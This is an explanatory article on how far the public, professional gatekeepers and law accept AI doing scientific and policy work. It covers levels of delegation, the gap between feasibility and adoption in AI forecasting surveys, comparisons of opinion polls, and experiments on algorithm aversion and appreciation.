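# Public acceptance of machines in science and policy-making, and its effect on the pace of automation

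## What it means to accept a machine in science or policy-making

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of science and government. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, search the literature, write code, prove theorems and draft policy papers. Public acceptance of this work means citizens, professional bodies and lawmakers are willing to let a machine do it and to treat the result as valid or binding. Survey researchers, psychologists, political theorists and lawyers each study part of the subject. It also matters to forecasters of automation, because people may refuse to use a machine that can do a job. It is an open question how much of the delay in automation comes from such refusal and how much from machines that cannot yet do the work well enough.

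In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) already cites. Whether a theorem in them is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its author, but nobody can safely use it until someone has checked it. A mathematician has to read the proof line by line, or run it through a proof-checking program and confirm that the program verified the same statement the theorem claims. An editor and referees have to agree before the result can enter the published record. Other mathematicians then have to think it sound enough to build on.

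Suppose a ministry asks a language model to draft a regulation on pesticide residues. Even if the draft is better than anything the ministry's lawyers would have written, it has no legal force until an official adopts it as the ministry's own text and a minister or parliament approves it, and a court may still strike it down. A good enough checking program could replace most of the human approvals needed to establish that a proof is correct. But better drafting can't replace the approval of a regulation, because a regulation binds people only when someone with the authority to approve it has done so.

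### Acceptance, adoption, trust and legitimacy

Acceptance is the willingness to let a machine do a task and to treat its result as valid or binding. Adoption is the use of a machine for a task, whether or not the people affected accept it. People trust a machine when they expect it to do the task well and are confident enough to rely on it. A decision is legitimate when people believe they ought to obey it even if they dislike it.

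In practice, people can trust a machine, use it, accept its results or obey its decisions without doing all four, and these don't always happen in that order.

People use machines they distrust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, did so. Language models from three companies drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines. The models produced references with the wrong year, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist, and the researchers plainly did not trust the drafts. They adopted the models almost completely, but this depended on each coauthor independently checking every reference in the manuscript before publication. The team took responsibility for any remaining errors.

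AI can also be widely adopted before the people it affects have consented to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures do not show whether the public consented. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the main findings of an international expert panel that reports every five years. One is that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it.

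People can trust a machine's judgment without accepting its authority. A defendant might believe that a program weighs evidence more accurately than a jury and still deny that its verdict binds her. These beliefs are consistent, because being accurate does not give the program the right to judge her.

### Levels of delegation

Acceptance also depends on how much people hand over. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

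| Level of delegation | Example from science | Example from policy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine assists | A model writes code that a biologist uses to analyse her data | A model drafts a briefing that an official rewrites and signs |
| The machine recommends | A program ranks compounds, and a chemist picks which to make | A program scores benefit claims, and a caseworker rules on each |
| The machine decides, subject to a human veto | An automated laboratory runs the next experiment unless a scientist stops it | A program issues permits that an official can cancel within a week |
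| The machine decides alone | A telescope's software picks the night's targets with no astronomer on duty | A program resets a road toll every few minutes |

The level depends on who can stop the result, not on how much of the work the machine did. RAND's models wrote most of the prose, but people made all the substantive decisions, so the case belongs in the top row. The toll program does very little work, but it belongs in a lower row because nobody approves any of it.

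*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that work "under human direction" need not involve a person at each change. The phrase is therefore loose enough to cover both a machine that waits for approval and one that carries on until somebody objects. A veto also gives people little control if they lack the time or knowledge to use it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would gradually move from "assistants" or "tools" to "autonomous AI developers", but disagreed about what would follow. The RAND team likewise expected software to take over much of the back-and-forth between drafts and reviews that its researchers did by hand in its own method.

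Accepting a machine at one level does not imply accepting it at the next. An editor who welcomes a program that checks the statistics in a submission has not agreed to one that rejects papers. The statement that people "accept AI in science" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the machine would be allowed to do.

### Who can refuse, and what else causes delay

People accept or reject machines through public opinion, professional gatekeepers and law. Public opinion works slowly and mostly indirectly, through elections, purchases and protest. Professional gatekeepers, whose approval a piece of work needs, decide particular cases, as when a journal accepts or rejects a paper. Law determines who may make a decision, often by requiring human sign-off, which is approval by a named person who is responsible for the result. These categories overlap (a parliament is a gatekeeper that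 also makes law), but the distinction is useful because the three can conflict. For example, a journal can ban a use of machines that most readers would tolerate, and hospitals can all refuse one that the law permits.

One profession's acceptance of machines may also affect how people outside it respond. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against simply conceding much of their own work to AI. He thought the political backlash would grow stronger than it already was if they set no clear boundaries. This is a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible, since outsiders may take one profession's concessions as a sign of what will happen to their own work.

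Refusal to accept machines is one of several limits on automation. A technical limit applies when machines cannot do a task well or cheaply enough. A social limit applies when people do not accept a machine doing the task, because of public opinion, professional rules or law, so the task stays with people or is delayed. A physical limit applies when a task takes the same time whether a person or a machine does it. A new drug can face all three: the model that designed the molecule may be unable to predict its side effects (technical), a regulator may insist that a physician sign off on the trial data (social), and patients need months to respond (physical). Removing one limit may save very little time if another causes an equally long delay.

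Usable machines often stand idle even though nobody has refused them. Diffusion, the spread of a usable technology through the organisations that could use it, varies in pace. Sarma and colleagues recount that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) notes that firms may be slow to adopt AI or may fail to absorb it into their workflows, and that its effects stay small until they do. An idle machine is therefore weak evidence of a social limit. Showing such a limit requires some evidence that a person or body with the power to refuse the machine used that power.

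### What the machines can do in late 2026

Technical limits have moved so quickly that figures from early 2026 are already out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview and cautioned that its test tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

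Progress was faster still in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the research institute Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems.

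A journal or ministry could safely delegate less than these numbers might suggest, because a system that finishes a task half the time also fails half the time. At about the time of METR's five-hour estimate, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, roughly a tenth as long. They also found performance "jagged", with systems that answer expert questions in science but miscount the objects in a picture. The half-hour figure is surely out of date, but there is still a gap between what a machine can do sometimes and what it can do reliably, and a gatekeeper has good reason to care about it.

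### Feasibility and permission in AI forecasting

The possibility that people might simply decline entered the theory of AI forecasting as an escape clause. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for an intelligence explosion. People will build machines as intelligent as themselves, those will lead to more intelligent machines, and these in turn to machines far beyond any human. He qualified the argument with the words "absent defeaters". Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people may be disinclined to build the next system, or somebody may actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means. (The machines, too, might be disinclined to build their successors.)

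Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain to appear, and he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the American government would not block such systems, for fear that a foreign power would build them first. However, his clause covers only whether people build the machines, and a society could readily build them but still exclude them from juries and ministries.

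Survey researchers have instead excluded human willingness from their questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, in a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to disregard anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has the same wording. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to build the system, and to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced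 laboratories could build a system for it within a year.

The definition excludes almost exactly the kind of objection the defendant has to a machine verdict. The aggregate answer, an even chance by 2047, therefore estimates when machines could do the work, and doesn't indicate whether a court, a journal or a voter would let them.

In the same survey, the researchers also asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, again with the instruction to think of feasibility. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, though the two questions look nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues do not know why. An occupation may bring physical work to mind where a task does not, and the respondents had just considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have read adoption into the question despite the wording. If so, the gap includes their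 guesses about how long society would resist automation, but the data cannot be used to isolate those guesses. The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

Some of the answers have held up poorly even as forecasts of feasibility. The 2023 respondents named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category when asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Less than three years later, the panel in Smith's account listed mathematics and software development among the fields AI was already transforming. The respondents also expected to wait 22 years for a machine that could prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals".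 Only editors and referees can decide what is publishable, so this question involves acceptance despite the attempt to exclude it.

Readers of such forecasts easily lose the distinction between capability and adoption. A well-known estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47% of employment in the United States was at high risk of automation, is based on a small panel's judgment in 2013 of which of 70 occupations were "completely automatable". *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* objects that the forecast assumes quick adoption. Sarma and colleagues spend several pages distinguishing when a capability exists, when organisations deploy it, and when society changes as a result. Yet their summary says the survey's date for the full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The human reviewers approved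 that sentence, whether a model or a person wrote it, although the question told respondents to avoid that reading.

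## What the public says it would let machines do

Grace and colleagues told AI researchers to leave public acceptance out of their forecasts. Pollsters have asked the public about it, and the answers are more consistent than headlines suggest. Most Americans would let AI help develop medicines or search benefit claims for fraud. Far fewer would give it any part in deciding how to govern the country, and very few would let it make serious decisions about people without supervision. The often-quoted results in which people seem to trust chatbots more than politicians came from a different question and a different kind of sample, so they are not directly comparable.

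### Science

The Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult in the country has some chance of selection. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 66% wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines, with 31% choosing a big role and 35% a small one. Another 18% wanted no role, and 16% were not sure. Half the sample, 2,505 people, answered this question, so the margin of error is a little over two percentage points.

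The word "role" doesn't specify how much is delegated. One respondent may have pictured a program that ranks compounds for a chemist, and another a program that decides which drug goes to patients. Most Americans evidently don't want to keep AI out of drug development, but the answers don't show how much of it they would hand over. No more than about a third of respondents wanted AI to play a big role in any of the ten areas listed, including weather forecasting (35%), which computers have done for decades.

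*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,465 people in the UK, found people much warier. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Support for public funding of scientific research was 77% in general and 42% when the research involved generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust both the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used generative AI.

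The 35-point fall is very large, but it is in support for public funding. Someone can oppose funding AI-assisted research and still believe its results, and someone who stops supporting the funding may have become neutral rather than hostile. The trust question is a closer measure of whether people accept a result as valid, and most respondents did not say that generative AI would lower their trust.

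Differences in question wording may explain why the British answers are much less favorable than the American ones. Pew asked about using AI to develop new medicines, a goal almost everyone wants, while the British respondents were asked about paying for the use of a particular tool, generative AI. That term may also remind people of invented references and chatbot-written essays, whereas "AI" in drug development may suggest the analysis of large amounts of data. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has run the two questions side by side.

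The British drop was steepest among people who were scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger or female. In most surveys about AI in government, by contrast, young and educated people are less sceptical than others. Part of the explanation may be that the drop is the difference between two levels of support, so it can be larger among people who strongly favour science funding to begin with. But scientifically literate people may also know more about how these tools go wrong. If so, better public understanding of science won't necessarily make AI-assisted research more popular.

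### Government

The 2,505 Americans who answered the question about medicines also said how large a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Only 4% wanted a big role, 23% wanted a small one, 60% wanted none, and 13% were not sure. Since the same people answered both questions, differences between samples cannot explain the gap between 66% for medicines and 27% for governing.

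Most respondents still accepted some government uses of AI. In that half of the sample, 70% wanted AI to have at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. In the other half, 61% wanted it to have at least a small role in identifying crime suspects, where a mistake can badly harm an innocent person, and 33% wanted the same for selecting jurors. Respondents seem more willing to let AI find things in large amounts of data than decide what the state should do or who should sit in judgment.

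The broadest international evidence comes from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a question on AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. It asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in future and rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the agencies would achieve each of six outcomes. A rating of 6 or more counted as confident.

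On average across member countries, 43% of respondents were confident that government use of AI would bring services better tailored to individual needs, and 42% that it would reduce costs. Fewer were confident about how agencies would treat people: 37% expected humans to keep the final say in critical areas, 35% expected fair treatment, 34% expected agencies to be open about where they use AI, and 32% expected them to protect personal information. Of the six outcomes, 35% of respondents were not confident of any, and 22% were confident of five or six.

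An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, covered a narrower use of AI, helping to process applications for social programmes. Of the respondents, 40% thought this was good for users, 25% thought it wasn't and 30% were uncertain.

None of these questions separates a machine that helps politicians from one that replaces them. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked about each separately, in online surveys in the UK and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions ..." on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). A companion paper, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), reports the answers to two more questions, about simple and complex administrative tasks.

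| Use of AI | Mean support, UK | Mean support, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Performing simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Performing complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In the UK, nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible rating to machines that make decisions for politicians, and almost half gave it to machines that assist members of parliament. The companion paper describes the British and Japanese publics as "relatively open" to AI in routine administration. This overstates British openness, since the British figure is below the midpoint. The Japanese figure is barely above it.

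The order of the rows is more informative than the levels. British respondents were slightly more willing to let a machine perform complex administrative work than to let it help their representatives, even though performing a task involves more delegation than assisting with it. So people must care about more than how much is delegated. They also seem to regard lawmaking, more than administration, as a task for people.

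Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the most recent survey, in which the university's researchers asked 5,154 American adults in July 2026 about AI's role in decisions about individuals: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said it should have no part in these decisions. Some would let AI help but not make the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. This is weaker evidence than a random sample, but the recruitment method is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

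The Rutgers questions are about applying rules to individual cases, such as a prisoner's parole, rather than making policy. But they describe levels of delegation more clearly than any of the other questions, and they are recent enough that 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

Results from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, seem to contradict all this. Its *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of those asked, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. It also reports that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", a claim that the organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* repeats.

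The 58% almost certainly measures people's trust in their own chatbot instead. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in which 1,052 people took part, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% said the same of elected officials. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, gives 58% and 30% in an article for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants.

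According to these accounts, participants rated chatbots and officials separately, and 58% trusted chatbots, whether or not they trusted officials more. The share who trusted a chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both.

The 58% figure is also at the high end of the range. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three survey rounds from March, May and August 2025 and puts trust in chatbots at 50%. The report that contains the 58% claim gives 55% elsewhere. Only 37% or 38% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* claims that the global public "consistently reported" this.

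The sample also doesn't represent the world, although the organisation describes it as "a representative sample of the globe". Banks explains that Prolific sets a quota for each region in proportion to its share of the world's population. In regions where it has many participants, it balances them by sex and country. Where people are harder to reach, it fills the places first-come, first-served. The quotas fix each region's share of the sample, but the people who sign up for online studies in, say, Southeast Asia may still differ from the rest of the region's population.

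The survey participants probably don't resemble the general public, at least in their use of AI. About half of the participants in the early rounds used AI every day by choice, and 71% felt that it had already made their lives better. Bengio and colleagues estimate that few people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI at all. Even in the United States, Rutgers found a year later that only 27% used it daily. Such a survey can show what frequent users think, which may matter a good deal as their numbers grow, but it overstates how much everyone else trusts AI.

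The survey setting may also affect people's answers. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, participants spend 15 to 60 minutes deliberating on a platform where they read and vote on one another's views. They may answer differently from people who are asked without any discussion beforehand. These results don't show whether discussion makes people more or less favourable towards AI.

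Other polls found less trust in AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites surveys in which most people did not trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice. In one of them, people trusted AI about as much as they trusted politicians, advertising executives and social media influencers.

### How the question changes the answer

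Even after a discount for the sample, 37% is much higher than Pew's 4% who want AI to have a big role in governing. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked. Agreeing that AI *could* make better decisions is a judgment about competence and doesn't commit anyone to handing those decisions over. The Collective Intelligence Project blurs this distinction when it writes that 38% "trust AI to make better decisions", which sounds much more like consent.

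The answers also depend on whom the machine is compared with. Pew, the OECD and the Rutgers researchers did not say whom the machine would replace, so respondents had to imagine someone, perhaps a reasonably careful official. The Collective Intelligence Project named government representatives, and only 28% to 30% of its participants trusted elected ones. Project Liberty rightly calls the comparison between chatbots and officials "apples-to-oranges". A chatbot mostly does what its user asks, while a representative has to weigh that user's wishes against everyone else's, raise taxes, and sometimes refuse. People could easily find the chatbot more obliging without wanting it to set the budget.

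Most of the evidence suggests that distrust of politicians does not make people want machines to govern. The distrust appears to extend to the machines that politicians would buy. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more willing both to let AI assist parliamentarians and to let it make decisions for them. In the UK, people with more trust were more likely to support assistance, but trust had no significant relationship with support for replacement. The OECD also found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI.

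Small differences in wording can also have a large effect on answers. The phrase "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" may have made some respondents picture a robot in the debating chamber, and part of the British hostility could be a reaction to that image. A separate group of Pew's questions avoids a common ambiguity by first establishing that the work was good. Respondents imagined hearing a speech by a local candidate, liking it, and then learning that the candidate had used AI to write it. Learning this made 71% feel less favourable towards the candidate and made no difference to 25%. When the example was a news article from which the reader had learned a lot, 56% became less confident in what they had learned. When it was a promising treatment from a doctor, 45% felt worse about the treatment after learning that AI had recommended it, and 41% did not change their view.

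Respondents had just imagined finding the work good, so they can't have reacted this way because it seemed poor. Some may have suspected that it contained errors they had missed, which is a sensible worry about a news article or a treatment but less so about a speech, since listeners can judge directly whether they agree with it. Yet the speech drew the survey's strongest reaction, perhaps because voters take a speech as evidence of what the candidate herself thinks. Later experiments on why people discount machine work address this more directly than polls can.

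Poll results can shift by ten points or more depending on whether pollsters count people with no opinion. In Pew's question on governing, 60% wanted no role for AI, but that rises to 69% if the 13% who were not sure are left out. Excluding unsure respondents also raises support for a role in medicines from 66% to 79%. This makes the public look more hostile to AI in government and more welcoming of it in medicine.

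Pickering and colleagues did drop them, along with everyone who skipped another question that the analysis needed. This cut the British sample from 1,322 to 990 and the Japanese one from 2,611 to 2,117. The main British finding holds even if none of the people dropped would have given the lowest rating to machines that take politicians' decisions, because close to 60% of the full sample still would have.

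The OECD keeps these respondents in its results. On each of the six outcomes, up to a quarter of respondents gave the neutral rating of 5 or answered "don't know", and the OECD counts neither answer as confident. Someone who chose 5 for all six would therefore fall into the 35% whom the OECD labels "very skeptical", despite expressing no doubt. It is safer to read this group as people who are not confident that any of the outcomes will happen, although the OECD describes them as believing that none will.

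Many people say they are unsure when pollsters offer that answer. When Pew asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them, 13% said yes, 54% said no and 33% were not sure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more than a third of Americans were unsure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Many of these people have presumably never had a reason to form a view, and a vivid success or failure could push them either way.

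### Differences between countries and groups

Countries differ widely, and so far nobody has explained the differences well. In the OECD survey, more than 40% of people in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia and the UK were confident of none of the six outcomes. Korea and Switzerland had notably more people with positive expectations. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where more people trust the government are not reliably more optimistic.

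Japanese respondents were more favourable than UK respondents on all four of Pickering and colleagues' questions, and the difference was greatest for machines that replace politicians. They point to a long-standing Japanese acceptance of robots. That may be right, but a comparison of two countries can't separate culture from other differences between them, including how people tend to answer surveys. Japanese respondents also stayed closer to the middle of the scale on the general questions about fear of AI and its benefits.

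Political divisions also differ between countries. In the UK, people on the right were more willing both to let AI assist members of parliament and to let it replace them. This fits the finding that British liberals reacted most strongly against AI in research. In Japan, political orientation made no significant difference to answers on either parliamentary question, although the paper's discussion section describes more support on the Japanese left.

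Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, draws mainly on North America and Europe and warns that attitudes can differ elsewhere. The largest study with broader coverage is Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. It analyses emerging and advanced economies separately because their patterns were so distinct.

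Small samples can make differences between regions look large. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that agreement with a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America, and concludes that universal rules for AI will fail. But Central Asia has about 1% of the world's people, so a round of 1,000 participants with proportional quotas would include only about ten people from there. The reported percentages match one and seven people out of eight, after rounding. The actual groups may have been a different size, but percentages from groups this small can't support a conclusion about how to govern AI.

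Within countries, the OECD found that 41% of people aged 50 and over were confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of those under 30. Younger people were hardly more likely to be very positive, but more of them had mixed views. The share confident of none was also higher among people with less education (42%) than among the highly educated (28%), and higher among women (38%) than men (31%). British graduates, however, were more willing than others to let AI assist members of parliament and less willing to let it replace them.

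The OECD also concludes that people who know more about AI tend to be more optimistic about its use in government. About three in ten of those who felt able to explain AI to someone else were very positive, compared with about one in ten of those who were unfamiliar with it. But people rated their own knowledge, and the Rutgers researchers found that such ratings are a poor guide to actual knowledge. Daily users of AI were much more likely than the average American to say that they understood the basics (82% against 59%), but when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 49%, against an average of 48%. The OECD's result may therefore reflect how comfortable people feel with AI rather than how well they understand it. Teaching the public how the systems work would not necessarily produce the same optimism.

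### What opinion predicts about behaviour

People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to whether they will use it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but 73% would let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% of people across the Melbourne study's countries intentionally use AI regularly, although about half don't feel they understand it. Some people have little choice, as 31% of employed Americans told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI.

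Objections to AI in government won't necessarily fade in the same way. A worried person who uses a chatbot gets the benefit herself, can check the answer and can stop whenever she likes. Someone whose welfare claim goes through a government program has none of these advantages and can't take the claim to another ministry. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* suggests that even its relatively favourable participants may accept software that acts for them only where human judgment and some means of redress remain. People could therefore use AI widely in private and continue to oppose machines that make binding decisions.

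Citizens who object to a government program can complain, go to court or vote, but the surveys above didn't measure whether they would, or what they would give up to avoid AI. Respondents didn't have to choose between a human caseworker with a six-month queue and a program that answers the next day, or between a drug found with AI and no drug. The results therefore don't show whether many of the 60% who want no AI in governing would change their vote over it, or whether most would never think about it again.

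A few signs suggest that governments take notice of public opinion. The OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found that the most common area was public services, which is also where people expect the most from AI. It interprets this as a match between deployment and public opinion. But routine services are also easier to automate than justice or lawmaking, so the same pattern could have appeared even if governments had ignored public opinion. Stronger evidence comes from programs that governments withdrew after an outcry, such as the algorithm that graded British school exams in 2020. People were reacting to particular grades, though, so a general survey a year earlier would have done little to predict the outcry.

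Surveys are more useful for predicting where objections will arise than for measuring the exact level of support. Pollsters using different samples and wording have found that people prefer machines that assist to machines that decide, and accept them more readily in routine administration than in politics. A ministry that wants to automate the sorting of applications can therefore expect less opposition than a parliament that wants a program to choose between bills.

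People can object only to uses of AI they know about. Pew found that 76% consider it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or a machine made a picture, video or text, but 53% have little or no confidence that they could. The candidate whose speech would put off 71% of listeners loses no support if none of them learns that AI was used, and a scientist who expects a third of the public to trust her less has a similar reason not to disclose it. According to Rutgers, about three-quarters of Americans want employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates or makes decisions about people. Where a journal or a law requires disclosure, the disapproval people express in surveys is much more likely to affect what happens to the work.

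## How people judge a machine's competence against a person's

Pew's poll couldn't show why people thought less of a speech they had liked once they learned that AI had written it. Psychologists can better separate the possible reasons by letting people bet money on a machine or a person, or by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its supposed source.

Experiments on how people judge machines against humans seem to conflict. In some, people show algorithm aversion, preferring a human judge to a machine that performs as well or better. In others, they show algorithm appreciation, giving more weight to the same advice when they think it comes from a machine. Most of the conflict is explained by differences in what participants knew about the machine's record, whose judgment it was compared with, and what the task was.

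### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Simple statistical formulas often forecast better than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed human forecasters of health and behaviour by about 10% on average. They suspected that people so often choose the human anyway because seeing the formula make mistakes discourages them from using it.

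In the first of five experiments, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They read a few facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with the rest of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In a practice stage, some participants made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw the model's forecasts and errors, some did both, and the rest skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

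The model was the better bet, worth $1.78 on average against $1.38. Yet people who had watched it were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat them. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It also happened when the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. (In the smaller of the two airline experiments, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win, but it was in the repeat with 1,036 people.)

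Participants seem to have judged the model more harshly for its mistakes than themselves for their own. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Making forecasts lowered people's confidence in their own judgment only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

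Another result complicates this explanation. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, while those who had watched it expected 15. People's expectations of themselves also halved with practice, from 17 to 8. The true figures were about 6 for the model and 2 for people. So participants did learn from their own mistakes. After practice they still expected more exact answers from the model than from themselves, but fewer of them would bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human. When they were equally confident in both, most bet on the human.

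In their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use a model's forecasts if they could adjust them. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting school students' maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 people, the shares were 47% with no changes allowed, 71% with changes of up to 10 percentiles and 68% with changes of up to 2.

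People who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most two percentiles, which is almost no control, changed them by only 1.33 on average. They made better forecasts than the group that could change nothing, because more of them used the model. When people could change half of the forecasts by any amount, about as many used the model, but in one experiment the gain in accuracy disappeared. People who could adjust the forecasts also kept their confidence in the model after it made mistakes and were more willing to continue using it.

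A ministry or laboratory could apparently persuade its staff to use a good model by letting them make small corrections to its output, with little loss of accuracy. But the participants in these experiments were the model's users, and a benefit claimant may not care that a caseworker can change her score by two points.

### When people prefer the machine's advice

Choosing between a machine and oneself mixes two attitudes, because people who reject the machine may simply be overconfident. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, avoided this by comparing machine advice with human advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

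weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45 in their final guesses, and those who thought it came from earlier participants gave it 0.30. The difference of 0.42 standard deviations is small to medium by the usual conventions in psychology. Both labels were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses of 415 people. An average of that many guesses deserves much more than half the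 weight, so even the people who thought the advice came from an algorithm relied on it too little.

People also preferred algorithms to human judgment when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm.

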